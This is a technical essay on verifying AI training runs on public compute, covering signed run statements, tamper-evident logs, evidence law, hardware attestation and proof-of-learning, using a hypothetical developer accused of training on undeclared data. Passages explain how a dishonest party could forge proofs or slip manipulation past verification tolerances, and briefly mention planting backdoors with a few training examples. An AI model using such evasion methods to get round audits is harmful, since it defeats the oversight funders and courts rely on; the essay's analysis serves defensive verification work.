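| The run | Start and end times, hashes of the training log and of the final weights | The scheduler's accounts |

Larkfield would fill in every line itself. Its signature would show that someone with Larkfield's key made these claims about a model file with that hash, but not that the claims were true. Larkfield could list five datasets, with a correct hash for each, and leave out a sixth.

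Tan and colleagues wrote mainly for companies that download models and worry that someone has tampered with them. They propose a program that inspects each model and its statements before the model enters a company's systems, then admits it, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. A valid signature is useful there because the signer is usually honest and the attacker is somebody else. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute over an award, where the signer is the suspect. The proposal is also untested so far, as the paper sets out a plan for experiments but reports none.

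A funder could make such statements more useful by having the operator and the developer sign separate parts. The operator could sign the start and end times, the nodes and the type of chip, which it observes directly, and the developer would sign the rest. A verifier would then know which claims depend on the developer's word alone. If one of those claims were false, it would be a clear breach that the developer could hardly blame on a vague final report.

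### When the state is both operator and accuser

In a dispute about public compute, the public body that accuses the developer may also hold most of the evidence.

Britain's state-owned Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The software was not working properly. The Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself, using its own records. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

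A tamper-evident log would have solved only part of the Horizon problem. Faults in Horizon made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and a hash chain would have preserved those false figures. But the High Court found in 2019 that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. If each branch had kept dated root hashes from a log of its accounts, it could have detected changes to past entries.

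English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common-law rule under which criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not. A defendant may need the operator's records to find such evidence. In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that a member of the House of Lords complained on 10 March 2026 that the presumption remained in place.

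The developer therefore needs to take its own evidence when it leaves the cluster. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, users pass each signed root to the auditors as soon as they receive it, so nobody can later roll the log back. Larkfield should also keep the entries for its own jobs, with their inclusion proofs. Suppose hardware faults caused the loss of 10,000 of its 40,000 unexplained GPU-hours, and the operator logged the faults but has since deleted the entries. Larkfield could produce its copies and proofs, and anyone with the signed root could confirm that the entries were once in the operator's log. If the funder is the accuser, at least one witness should be independent of it, such as a cluster in another country or a commercial timestamp service.

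### Keeping evidence for years

The complaint against Larkfield arrives after three years. By then, an operator with deletion rules like Discoverer's may no longer have the job records. A stored root hash is little help once the log entries are gone, because nobody can recover them from it.

A log of this kind is too small for storage space to be a good reason to delete it. At 200 bytes each, a million records take up 200 megabytes, about a five-hundredth of the size of one of Larkfield's checkpoints. A sensible retention period would last until the funder can no longer enforce the conditions, rather than ending some months after the project. Operators who need to delete old entries can use another of Crosby and Wallach's techniques, which lets them remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that they removed no others.

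The certificate for a signing key typically expires after a few years, and anyone who steals the key can backdate a signed statement to before the theft. A timestamp from an outside service solves both problems by showing that the signature existed before the key expired or was stolen. Hash functions can also fail. Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 for their scheme, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An archive can protect its records by hashing them again with a newer function and getting a new timestamp before the old function becomes unsafe. These measures don't ensure that anyone could still repeat the recorded computation on later machines.

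A log that nobody can change can conflict with data protection law. A scheduler's entries contain usernames and file paths, which often identify people. EU law requires operators to delete personal data that they no longer need, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. One solution is to log only a hash of the personal details combined with a long random string, and to store the details and the string elsewhere. Once the operator deletes both, nobody can recover the person's name from the hash by guessing. A regulator might still treat the hash as personal data, so operators would need legal advice.

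Developers will also want to protect trade secrets, such as the data mixture or the settings that made a run succeed. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme helps by giving each entry a type and encrypting it under its own key. The trusted machine gives a verifier the keys only for the types that verifier may read. Because the program computes the chain from the encrypted entries, the verifier can check the whole chain while reading only some of the entries. An auditor could read which datasets Larkfield declared without learning its step sizes. The trusted machine can derive every key, though, so Larkfield would have to trust whoever runs it with its secrets.

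### Rules for machine records in court

A party that offers a record in a United States federal court must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence that the record is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows the party to do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that Rule 902(13) allows the party to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. The cluster's chief engineer could certify the scheduler's records this way.

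Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data that have the same hash as the original, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A certificate under this rule would show that the funder's copy of the log matched the file on the operator's disk on the day of copying, but not whether somebody had edited that file before then. Detecting an earlier edit would still require an outside anchor.

The certificate's wording also matters. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Several courts treated authenticity and accuracy as one question. A court in Mississippi held that movement data from a delivery truck was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not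 address the accuracy of the system. A court in New York refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages before trial, because the government's certificate did not establish their origins or reliability. An engineer who certifies a cluster's log should therefore confirm that the copy is exact and explain how the scheduler records times and nodes and why those entries are accurate.

American courts also distinguish between what a machine recorded and what a person typed. The rule against hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements, can apply to a typed label such as "public_documents_07" but generally not to a start time that the scheduler generated. The funder could use the label against Larkfield as Larkfield's own statement. To rely on the label itself, Larkfield would normally have to show that it kept such records as a regular part of its business.

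Evidence produced by AI systems may face stricter rules, which would affect classifiers that infer what a job was doing from GPU or power readings. If an expert witness relies on such a classifier, the court already examines its reliability under Rule 702. A federal committee has proposed a new Rule 707 for cases without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a revised draft that would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain the system anyway. The committee did not recommend adopting it yet. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June 2026, and the *Texas Law Review* essay says the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

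The European Union gives some of these tools a legal status of their own in its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services. National supervisors grant "qualified" status to providers that meet its requirements, and courts then presume certain things about the provider's records:

- For a qualified timestamp, courts presume that the date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since.
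- For data in a qualified electronic archive, they presume integrity and origin for as long as the provider preserves it.
- For a qualified electronic ledger, they presume that the records are in the right chronological order and unaltered.

None of these presumptions covers whether an entry is true. A court could presume that Larkfield's entry about step 200,000 was three years old and unchanged, but would still have to decide whether the batch contained public documents. Records from services without qualified status are admissible, but the party offering them has to prove what the court would otherwise presume.

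The technical standards for ledgers closely resemble the methods above. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531, which the European Commission adopted in December 2025, requires providers to link records with hash lists or hash trees, using SHA-256 or a hash function at least as strong. Users must sign or seal what they submit to show its origin. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025) sets the standards for archives. The eIDAS articles on archives and ledgers date from 2024, after Britain had left the EU, so they do not govern a dispute over Isambard-AI in a British court. An operator in Sofia could benefit from eIDAS without a whole ledger by keeping its own Merkle log and sending the root to a qualified timestamp service every hour.

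## Attestation by hardware

Larkfield could log a false name for its training data because its own program wrote the entry and its own key signed it. Hardware attestation removes the developer's control over both steps. A program that the developer cannot alter without detection hashes the data as training reads them. A key inside a chip then signs the result, together with a fingerprint of the program. The record would identify the newspaper archive by the hash of its contents, whatever Larkfield had called the file.

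### From a key in the chip to a signed report

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs, and no software, firmware or host machine can read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, a safeguard called secure boot.

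Secure boot keeps out unapproved software but leaves no evidence for an outsider. For that, engineers use measured boot, in which each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before starting it. On many computers the hashes go to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard. The TPM combines each new hash $m$ with the current value $r$ of a register:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}}, m).$$

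A hardware register holds the latest hash in a hash chain. Software can extend the chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so a malicious program cannot erase the record of what started before it.

A verifier can then ask for a signed report:

1. The verifier sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The chip signs the register's value and the challenge with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the maker.
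4. The verifier compares the register's value with a reference value, computed from software that it trusts.

The challenge shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked for it.

A TPM records which software started but does not protect it afterwards. An administrator can change a program in the computer's memory without changing the TPM's register.

### Isolated environments on processors and GPUs

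A trusted execution environment protects a program while it runs. The processor isolates part of the memory from the machine's operator and encrypts it with keys the operator never holds. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary training software can run in such a "confidential" virtual machine.

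With TDX, a trusted Intel module hashes the virtual machine's contents at launch, and the processor puts this hash into an internal report. An enclave checks the internal report and signs a version for outsiders. The report also has a field where software inside the virtual machine can put its own data.

Most of the arithmetic in training happens on GPUs, so a verifier needs a report from the GPU as well as the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how two generations of NVIDIA chips extend the protection to the GPU. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and configuration. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine also agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other.

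### How a training run gets into the report

Neither report describes the training. If the data arrive after launch, the launch hash is the same whether Larkfield trains on public documents or on the newspaper archive. Software inside the environment therefore has to hash the data, the code, the settings and any starting weights. After the last training step, it hashes the final weights, puts all these hashes, or one hash that covers them, into the free field and requests a signed report.

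AICert, an open-source tool from the company Mithril Security, applies the idea with a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that the tool turns a training configuration into a signed card that links the output weights to hashes of the code and data. It is a proof of concept for fine-tuning only, and Millet gives no model sizes or running costs. His suggestion that developers could use such cards to prove they did not train on copyrighted data goes too far, because a hash cannot show who owns the texts in a file.

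In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of attestation inside SGX enclaves. They trained six small networks, with between 12,000 and 14.7 million weights, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, and took 1.4 seconds for the largest network, which trained for almost eleven hours. But the enclaves could use only a CPU, and one network for film reviews took two and a half days to train, although it had fewer than 2 million weights.

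PAL\*M, a later system from some of the same researchers, also covers the GPU. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) tested it in a TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a collection of books for nearly seven hours. Hashing and attestation added 0.014% overhead when the dataset fitted into protected memory and 5.6% when it stayed on disk. They also fine-tuned three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights by training a small set of added weights, with at most 2.3% overhead. These figures exclude the overhead of isolation because the baseline runs were also inside TDX.

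Data on disk cost more because the operator could swap a record after the program had hashed the dataset but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of reading. Training usually reads records in random order, though, and a hash chain would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which for one pass through the data is

$$M = \prod_i h(d_i, i) \bmod q,$$

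where $d_i$ is record number $i$, $h$ turns the record and its number into a very large number, and $q$ is a prime of 2,048 bits. The order of multiplication makes no difference to the product. Including the record's number exposes a disk that returns record 7 when the program asked for record 5.

Dataset publishers are more likely to provide an ordinary hash than a multiset hash. PAL\*M can attest that both hashes belong to the same data, which took 5.6 minutes for 1% of the book collection. But a verifier who wants to repeat the run also needs the order in which training used the records, and neither hash includes it.

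Hashing would not slow Larkfield down. If each GPU matched the Apertus team's rate, Larkfield's 256 GPUs would process about 1.8 million tokens per second, or about 1,800 records of the length used for GPT-2. PAL\*M takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds to hash a record, so four or five processor cores could keep up.

### From one GPU to 256

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, is mainly for one GPU at a time. An eight-GPU mode exists, but it does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic, but support for using them together is recent. In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the Blackwell B200 only for single-GPU use. NVIDIA now supports up to eight B200s or B300s in one confidential virtual machine.

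*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports training speeds on a server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on lengthened a training step for a model with 41 billion weights from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a model of about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token, and 24% when the first model was trained with 8-bit numbers. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and all the delay came from encrypting traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA's advertised figure of up to 98% of normal performance is for answering users' requests, not training.

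A 13% slowdown would add 7,800 GPU-hours to Larkfield's main run. The run's size is the larger difficulty, because it uses 256 GPUs, or 32 servers of this kind, and a single server would need more than ten months for the same work.

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through the network cards. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through the processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At every step, Larkfield's servers combine their gradients, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a common method that splits the work among the eight GPUs in each server, each GPU sends and receives about 3.4 gigabytes. This takes about a third of a second in each direction, compared with 1.7 seconds for the whole step. Some of the transfer could overlap with computation, but encrypting traffic between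 the servers would add time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers.

The verifier would also have more to check. Larkfield would have to supply reports from 32 virtual machines and 256 GPUs, plus evidence that the servers exchanged gradients only with one another. Each server could hash its own share of the data, and multiplying the results would give the multiset hash of the whole. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, including what happens if one server is corrupt.

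Newer hardware reduces the number of separate machines in a run. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with confidential computing across the whole rack. Larkfield's run would fit in four of these racks. The system is entering production, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

### What was loaded and what was executed

A launch hash shows which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software then ran as intended. Widely used machine-learning libraries contain bugs, and an attacker who exploits one can replace weights after the program has hashed them, or divert the program to other code, without changing the launch hash. A dishonest developer could supply the malicious input that exploits the bug.

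*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system the PAL\*M group built to close this gap. EVOLVE adapts proof of execution, an idea from research on very small computers. During compilation, a tool redirects most memory writes through a monitor in the virtual machine's start-up firmware. It also redirects indirect calls, where the function to call is determined only while the program runs.

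Before each request, the monitor records which operation the user has asked for. It keeps four flags, which show whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether any code made a forbidden write and whether any code made a forbidden call. If the user asks for model A and code belonging to model B tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and clears the flag for writes. At the end, it puts the input, the output and the flags into the signed report, and the verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1.

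The researchers tested EVOLVE on decision trees and small neural networks that sort data into classes, such as species of iris. The largest model took up 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for the decision trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long, but EVOLVE added less than two milliseconds to every request. Each check on a write takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown was greatest for networks that compute little between writes.

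EVOLVE is for customers who want to verify that an answer came from the model they requested, not a cheaper one. It would do little for Larkfield's training run. The monitor cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system, which EVOLVE does not yet support. Its rules protect the input, the output and the monitor's own data, so corrupting weights stored elsewhere in memory would not necessarily clear a flag. Training also changes the weights at every step, so a monitor would have to distinguish proper updates from improper ones.

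### From a valid report to a claim about the data

Suppose Larkfield produces a valid report that ties its published weights to five declared datasets. It argues that the report verifies, so the model came from these data. The argument needs five premises:

1. Only genuine chips hold the signing keys that the makers have certified.
2. The firmware isolates the environment as the makers say it does.
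3. Nobody has tampered with the hardware.
4. The code in the environment trains on the data it hashes and on nothing else.
5. The hashed files contain what Larkfield says they contain.

If a signing key leaks, whoever has it can sign reports about runs that never took place. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to the chip makers to prevent. The makers can revoke a leaked key, but older reports signed with it also become suspect unless an outside timestamp shows they were signed before the leak. A European funder would also have to trust American companies, since Intel or AMD certifies the processor and NVIDIA the GPU.

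A report from Larkfield's training would identify the firmware versions in use, and researchers might find a serious flaw in one of them three years later. The signature would still be valid, but the verifier would have to determine whether anyone could have exploited the flaw during the run. Larkfield should therefore keep the makers' certificates and reference values with the report, in case the makers stop publishing them.

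Researchers have defeated such environments when they had physical access to the machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as listening in on the connections between chips, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". The PAL\*M and EVOLVE papers exclude physical attacks. Protection against the excluded attacks depends on the data centre's locks and staff.

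Someone also has to review the code. The report contains a hash of the program, but a verifier who has never read the program learns very little from the hash. The program could hash five datasets and train on a sixth. In Laminator's design, a trusted party can certify which claims a program with a given hash may be used to attest. A funder could commission one such review and let many projects use the approved program.

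Confidential computing normally protects a customer from the operator, and the customer may be free to log in to its own virtual machine. In a dispute over an award, however, the customer is the one suspected of cheating. If Larkfield could log in after launch and edit the training program, the launch hash would not change. The approved software must therefore block Larkfield from logging in after launch. Many developers would find this hard to accept, especially because confidential mode also disables the GPU counters they use to find slow code.

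The verifier can check the data easily if they come from a public source that has published a hash. Perhaps four of Larkfield's datasets do, but Larkfield collected the fifth itself, so no outside hash exists for it. Someone has to open that file and look for newspaper articles, which is possible only if Larkfield has kept the file. If all five premises hold, Larkfield has shown where this model came from, but nothing about runs it did not attest.

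### Custody when the state owns the building

Larkfield uses the public cluster remotely, so it would need help from the staff to attack the hardware physically. The operator has physical access and may belong to the same state as the funder. A ministry might want a false report to show that a project it paid for succeeded, or to support an accusation. Attestation on a public cluster therefore protects the funder from Larkfield better than it protects Larkfield from the state. The usual precautions for valuable evidence would help, such as seals, cameras, a rule that nobody works on the servers alone, and inspections by someone both sides accept. As with logs, timestamps from abroad would make a later forgery easier to spot.

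The usefulness of attestation also depends on the setup. NVIDIA describes one for AI companies that rent dedicated machines, in which the tenant controls the whole software stack. The infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's administrators are trusted. This suits a company that wants to hide its weights from the data centre, but it would do little for a funder who doubts Larkfield, because the funder would have to trust Larkfield's administrators to accept the evidence.

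### Supercomputers without virtual machines

NVIDIA's GPU attestation, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. A scheduler such as Slurm normally starts a job directly on a node's operating system, so an ordinary supercomputer job cannot use this attestation.

An operator with suitable hardware could reserve some nodes for attested jobs and start a virtual machine on them for each job. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers a version of the system for containers, requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so two projects could not share a server. This would hardly affect Larkfield's main run, which fills whole servers, but a small trial run would leave most of a server's GPUs idle.

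Several of Europe's public clusters lack suitable hardware. Isambard-AI and Alps use NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which pair a GPU with an Arm-based processor that lacks TDX, SEV and Arm's own equivalent. LUMI uses AMD GPUs, so NVIDIA's attestation does not apply. Operators cannot add the missing features with a software update, but a state can ask for them when it buys its next machine.

Until then, operators could make more use of TPMs, which do not need a virtual machine. On servers that have them, the operator could use them to prove to outsiders which system software each node started. That software could hash every file a job opens, and Larkfield, as an ordinary user, could not interfere with it. The operator's administrators could interfere, so a funder would have to trust them, as it already does with the scheduler's records. The hashes would show which files Larkfield's job read,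 but not that training on those files produced the weights.

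## Proof-of-learning: checking a run by repeating parts of it

A verifier can check a training run without special hardware by repeating the training between two checkpoints and comparing the result with the second one. If the developer invented a checkpoint or trained on undeclared data, the two should differ. The records needed for this check are called a proof-of-learning, although they don't prove as much as the name suggests.

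### The 2021 definition

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, defined the proof as four lists, $(\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$:

- $\mathbb{W}$ contains the weights, saved every $k$ steps.
- $\mathbb{I}$ names the training examples that went into each step.
- $\mathbb{H}$ contains signatures of those examples, which serve as commitments to the data.
- $\mathbb{A}$ holds everything else a repeat needs, such as the step size, the optimizer and the design of the network.

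The developer signs the proof and publishes or timestamps the signature. The verifier then works through the following steps:

1. Check the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test compares them with the declared random distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and choose the stretches with the largest movements.
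3. Get the data for those stretches and compare them with the signatures.
4. Load the checkpoint $W_t$ and repeat $k$ steps, which gives new weights $W'_{t+k}$.
5. Accept the stretch if
$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta ,$$
where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

For a model trained with Adam, the checkpoints also have to include the optimizer state.

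Jia and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 small pictures. They measured errors as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Repeating a single step gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 0.1%. When they repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and batches, the final weights differed by about 95%.

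A verifier therefore has to restart from recorded checkpoints often enough to keep the error small. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough in these experiments. Many developers already save checkpoints that often, so the proof added little to their storage.

The test for random starting weights was sensitive enough that ResNet-20 failed it after about seven training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were barely better than guessing. So Larkfield could hardly pass off another company's finished model as a random start. It could make the check simpler by recording the random seed and the code that generated the weights, so that a verifier could regenerate them.

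Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. In later papers, researchers produced false proofs that passed the check with less computation.

### The odds of catching a false stretch

A verifier who chooses stretches at random can calculate the chance of finding a false one. If a fraction $f$ of the stretches is false and the verifier checks $n$ of them, the chance of drawing at least one false stretch is about

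$$1 - (1-f)^n .$$

If 1% of the stretches in a training record are false, a verifier who repeats 300 randomly chosen stretches has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of catching at least one false one. If one in 100,000 is false, the chance is only 0.3%. These figures assume that every false stretch fails when the verifier repeats it, and that the developer could not predict which stretches the verifier would choose.

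If Larkfield mixed the newspaper archive evenly into its data, every stretch of training would contain some of the articles, and repeating any stretch with only the declared data should fail. Random checks would probably miss the archive if Larkfield trained on it in one short burst.

Larkfield saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so its run has only 100 stretches. Repeating one takes about 600 GPU-hours. Ten checks would use a tenth of the main run's computation and, if exactly one stretch were false, would have a 10% chance of finding it.

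Shorter stretches take less compute to check but make the record larger. With a checkpoint every five steps, 300 checks would take about 180 GPU-hours in total, but Larkfield would have to store 100,000 checkpoints of 98 gigabytes each, or 9.8 petabytes.

The same format needs about 1 terabyte per checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights:

$$70 \times 10^{9} \times 14 \text{ bytes} = 0.98 \text{ terabytes}.$$

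A supercomputer centre could keep a hundred of these checkpoints, which take up 98 terabytes, but no funder is likely to pay to store a hundred thousand, which take up 98 petabytes. Large models will therefore have long stretches between checkpoints, where honest repeats drift furthest from the record.

### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round the result of almost every operation in training, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the format can't represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

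A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different types of GPU split them differently. Even on one GPU, the order of addition can depend on which part finishes first. The circuits that multiply matrices also cause differences. Badash and colleagues describe a multiplication of two short lists of numbers that gives 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0 on an L40S. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) explain in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that these circuits do not follow the usual standard for computer arithmetic, and that results differ between generations.

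Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small differences grow. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes test runs that used the same starting model, random seed and division of work among GPUs. Their measured errors matched for two steps and diverged at the third.

Developers can reduce the problem with stricter software settings. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* separates fixing the random seeds, which adds little overhead, from making every bit of a run repeatable, which can slow training down. vLLM's *Reproducibility* requires users to remove one fast software library, forbid certain algorithms, fix how the GPUs combine their results and reserve a set amount of memory for matrix calculations. Such settings can make a run repeatable on the same type of machine, but they do not make two types of GPU produce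 the same results.

### What a tolerance lets through

A tolerance has to be larger than the honest error and smaller than any deviation that matters, and sometimes no such value exists. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in a set of honest repeats. That error varied between training runs, so the tolerance for one image classifier ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a stretch. In one case, a simulated cheat computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch. The recorded weights at the end were off by 58% of the distance moved, but the stretch passed because the tolerance was 65%.

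In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much deliberate manipulation a tolerance allows. Their simulated cheat pushed Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. When the verifier compared weights after every step, none of the attempts succeeded. With 100 steps between checkpoints, 13% succeeded, and with 2,000 steps, all did. The rates would be lower for harder targets, since Su and colleagues chose questions on which the model was nearly undecided, but Larkfield's stretches of 5,000 steps are longer than any they tested.

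A failed check does not prove dishonesty either. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn in *OpGuard* that software bugs and hardware faults can corrupt a large training run and go unnoticed until much later. If a faulty GPU corrupted one of Larkfield's stretches, a repeat on working GPUs would give different weights. Before accusing Larkfield, the funder should repeat the stretch a second time and check the operator's logs for signs of a fault.

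### Rounding logs

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) showed how to check a run without a tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer computes each operation with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result to 32 bits. Two GPUs normally disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes the difference.

Rounding fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for every rounded value. The verifier follows the log in the close cases and gets the same weights to the last bit.

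The method worked for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for training ResNet-50 from scratch and for fine-tuning GPT-2. With it, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

ResNet-50's log took up more than 90 megabytes per step after compression, so a full run of 78,000 steps would fill about 7 terabytes. The model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes. GPT-2's log was smaller, at about 18 megabytes per step, but each step processed only 512 tokens, compared with about 3 million for Larkfield. At GPT-2's rate per token, Larkfield's log would grow by more than 100 gigabytes per step, which is more than a full checkpoint. A model with 7 billion weights would also have more values to round for each token. Most of the log is unnecessary, since the verifier needed only about 25 entries per step to correct its rounding,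 but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

Identical weights make disputes quick to settle. Suppose Larkfield hashed its weights after each of its 500,000 steps and built a Merkle tree from the hashes. A verifier repeats the run, builds its own tree and compares the roots. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run. If those match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the range this way, and after about 19 comparisons they find the first step on which they disagree. A court's expert then has to repeat only that step to see who is right.

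But the verifier must first repeat the run up to the point of disagreement, which could take all 60,000 GPU-hours. A funder might pay for that in a serious dispute but not as a routine check.

### Fixing the order of every sum

The company Gensyn removed differences in results between machines by fixing the order of additions in every sum. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs in about four weeks. Gensyn's software lets anyone repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary processor, an Apple GPU or an NVIDIA GPU and get exactly the same weights.

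Gensyn published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Because the run can be repeated exactly, a verifier can check a single step without needing a stored checkpoint for every step. The verifier starts from the last checkpoint before that step, repeats the training from there and compares hashes along the way. The hashes for the whole run take up less than 3 megabytes, while the checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes, at two bytes per weight for the weights themselves and eight for Adam's averages.

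Repeating a false step also exposes it, however small its effect. Donaghy and colleagues stress this because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. They propose that many volunteers each check some steps until together they have covered the whole run.

On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary software trained a model of the same design about five times as fast as Gensyn's did. Computing the hashes added about six seconds per step, which widens the gap to nearly seven times. Gensyn also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic to save time, which left the model slightly less accurate than a 16-bit version. At a fivefold slowdown, Larkfield's main run would need 300,000 GPU-hours, three times its whole award.

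The slowdown may shrink. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one team lost about 61.5% of a model's speed by making its answers exactly repeatable, and that another team cut the loss to about 34%. Those results are for inference, which is simpler than training. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), also on inference, gets identical results for one common type of layer on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. A funder could ask for exact repeatability in small runs now, but demanding it for large ones would be unreasonable.

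### OVIG and SciCheck

OVIG, the system Su and colleagues built, keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients. Before the developer starts, someone trains honestly for a short stretch and repeats it on several types of GPU. They record how much the gradients differ for most weights, for the worst few per cent and at points in between. When the verifier repeats one of the developer's stretches, it computes two gradients on the same batch, one from its own final weights and one from the developer's. The stretch fails if the differences exceed the recorded limits at any of these points. OVIG checks the whole range because a single total could hide a large change in a few weights.

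Su and colleagues calibrated these limits on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They tested OVIG on Qwen3-4B, two classifiers and an image generator, using four kinds of cheating: skipping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with less precision and altering the data. OVIG rejected every dishonest stretch that it repeated. It also stopped every attempt to push models towards wrong answers, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. It rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches in the main tests, and at most 1.1% when the limits came from a different dataset.

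For a training run of a million steps, repeating 5% of the stretches would add 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes (units slightly larger than terabytes and gigabytes). These figures come from fine-tuning only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with an optimizer that keeps no running averages. Larkfield trains all 7 billion weights and uses Adam, so the same spacing would require about 25 terabytes of storage. Su and colleagues do not study attacks on the optimizer state.

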